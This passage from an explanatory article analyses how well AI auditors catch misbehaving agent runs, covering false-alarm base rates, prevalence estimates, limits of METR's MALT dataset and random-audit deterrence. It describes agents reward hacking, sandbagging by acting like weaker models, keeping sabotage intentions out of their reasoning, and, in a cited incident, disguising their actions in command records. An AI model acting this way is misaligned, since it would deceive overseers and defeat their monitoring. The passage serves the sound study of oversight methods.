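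OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 catches in the pilot. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio requires about 3% or 4% of runs to be bad. A company where 0.1% of runs are bad would get more than 60 false alarms for every catch.

For half the flags to be right when 0.1% of runs contain misbehaviour, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08% with no loss in the catch rate. Raising the score at which an auditor flags a run may not achieve this, because METR found that most auditors rarely gave scores between the two extremes, which leaves few useful thresholds. Testers also couldn't confirm so low a rate with MALT, because it would produce only about one false alarm in 1,014 harmless runs.

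Making each flag quicker to check may be more practical. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, a test in which the auditor must list the exact commands that make up a reward hack. If a reviewer can go straight to those commands and reject a false alarm in one minute instead of ten, the 850 hours fall to about 85.

### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are unsuitable where a company must catch nearly every bad run, but extremely useful for estimating how common bad runs are. If testers know an auditor's error rates, they can correct the estimate for them, as epidemiologists do when they estimate the prevalence of a disease from an imperfect test.

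The flagged runs consist of the bad runs that the auditor catches and the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = prevalence × detection rate + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate

Solving for prevalence gives:

prevalence = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Dana's company flagged 5.075% of its runs. The formula gives (5.075 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 0.1%, which is correct even though over 98% of the flags were wrong.

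The weakness is that the calculation depends on a difference of 0.075 percentage points between two much larger numbers. If the company believes the false-alarm rate is 4.9% instead of 5%, the estimate rises to 0.23%. If it believes the rate is 5.1%, the estimate is negative. The same mistake hardly matters when misbehaviour is common:

| True prevalence | Flag rate | Estimate assuming 5% false alarms | Estimate assuming 4.9% |
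|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 5.075% | 0.1% | 0.23% |
| 2% | 6.5% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

Nobody knows an auditor's false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point. If an auditor flags 51 of MALT's 1,014 confirmed harmless runs, the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is about 3.9% to 6.6%. Given Dana's flag rate, that interval is consistent with a prevalence of misbehaviour anywhere from zero to about 1.5%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 730,000 harmless runs with reliable labels.

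Even if the company knew the false-alarm rate exactly, it couldn't distinguish its 100 bad runs from none. The number of false alarms in 100,000 runs typically varies by about 70 from chance alone, while a prevalence of 0.1% adds only 75 flags. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore right for behaviour that appears in several per cent of runs, but not for the rare incidents that companies fear most.

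For rare behaviour, having people check some of the flags works better. If reviewers read a random 500 of Dana's 5,075 flagged runs, they should find about eight bad ones. That suggests about 80 bad runs among all the flags, and dividing by the 80% catch rate gives 100 in total. With only eight cases, the uncertainty is still large, from roughly 40 to 200 bad runs, but this method doesn't use the false-alarm rate. It relies instead on the reviewers' judgement and a realistic catch rate.

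### What labelled examples cannot show

The catch rates from MALT probably overstate how well auditors would do in real work. METR found its natural reward hacks partly through keywords and AI classifiers, so the dataset over-represents hacks that leave traces a model can notice. A hack with a plausible score and no suspicious words could have escaped both METR's search and the auditors, and it wouldn't be counted as a miss.

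The gap between the examples and real misbehaviour may be wider for sandbagging. An agent that writes "I want to sabotage this task" is easier to catch than one that keeps its intentions out of its reasoning. When METR made the reasoning vaguer, shorter, multilingual or full of irrelevant remarks, the auditors did about as well as before. But METR told the model writing the vague version to preserve any mention of sabotage, so that test shows only that auditors can cope with an obscure style.

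A skilled sandbagger could behave like a weaker model, so its transcript might contain nothing to find. METR suggests comparing an agent's performance across many tasks. Stein, Brown and colleagues make the same point in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* about sabotage and other misconduct that an auditor can't recognise from one transcript. A catch rate for single transcripts doesn't measure how well an auditor finds misbehaviour by comparing many of them.

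The harmless runs are also unrepresentative, because 988 of the 1,014 came from two related models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The false-alarm rate, 5% in METR's tests, might be higher or lower for another developer's agents. A company would need to measure the rate on its own agents' work, and again whenever it changed the model behind them.

Human labels contain errors too. Suppose reviewers had overlooked misconduct in ten of the 1,014 runs, and the auditor flagged eight of them. Those eight correct flags would count as false alarms. The auditor's actual false-alarm rate would be 4.3% instead of the measured 5%, so it would flag only about 4.4% of Dana's runs. Using the measured rate, the formula would give a negative prevalence, and the company might conclude that it had no bad runs. Labelling errors are much more common among the runs that nobody checked. If 6% of those are bad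 but counted as good, a perfect auditor would appear to have a false-alarm rate of 6%.

Some disagreements have no clear answer. METR labelled a run as bad if the agent attempted the behaviour, even unsuccessfully, and says that what counts as an attempt can be a matter of interpretation.

The agents in MALT can't respond to the auditor, but future agents might. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) argues from an economic model that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. Some agents will stop misbehaving because the risk of being caught is too high, while others will put more effort into concealment. An auditor that caught 80% of bad runs in a test might catch a smaller share in real use, even if the total number of violations fell.

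Their model also suggests that an auditor doesn't have to catch most violations to deter them. Developers set the penalties in an agent's training, so they can make the penalties large enough for rare, random audits to work. If cheating earns an agent one point, and an auditor checks 1% of runs and catches 80% of the cheating in them, a penalty above 125 points means that cheating loses points on average. This works only if the agent can't predict which runs the auditor will check and can't destroy the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents had already developed ways to make their actions look like different ones in a record of computer commands.
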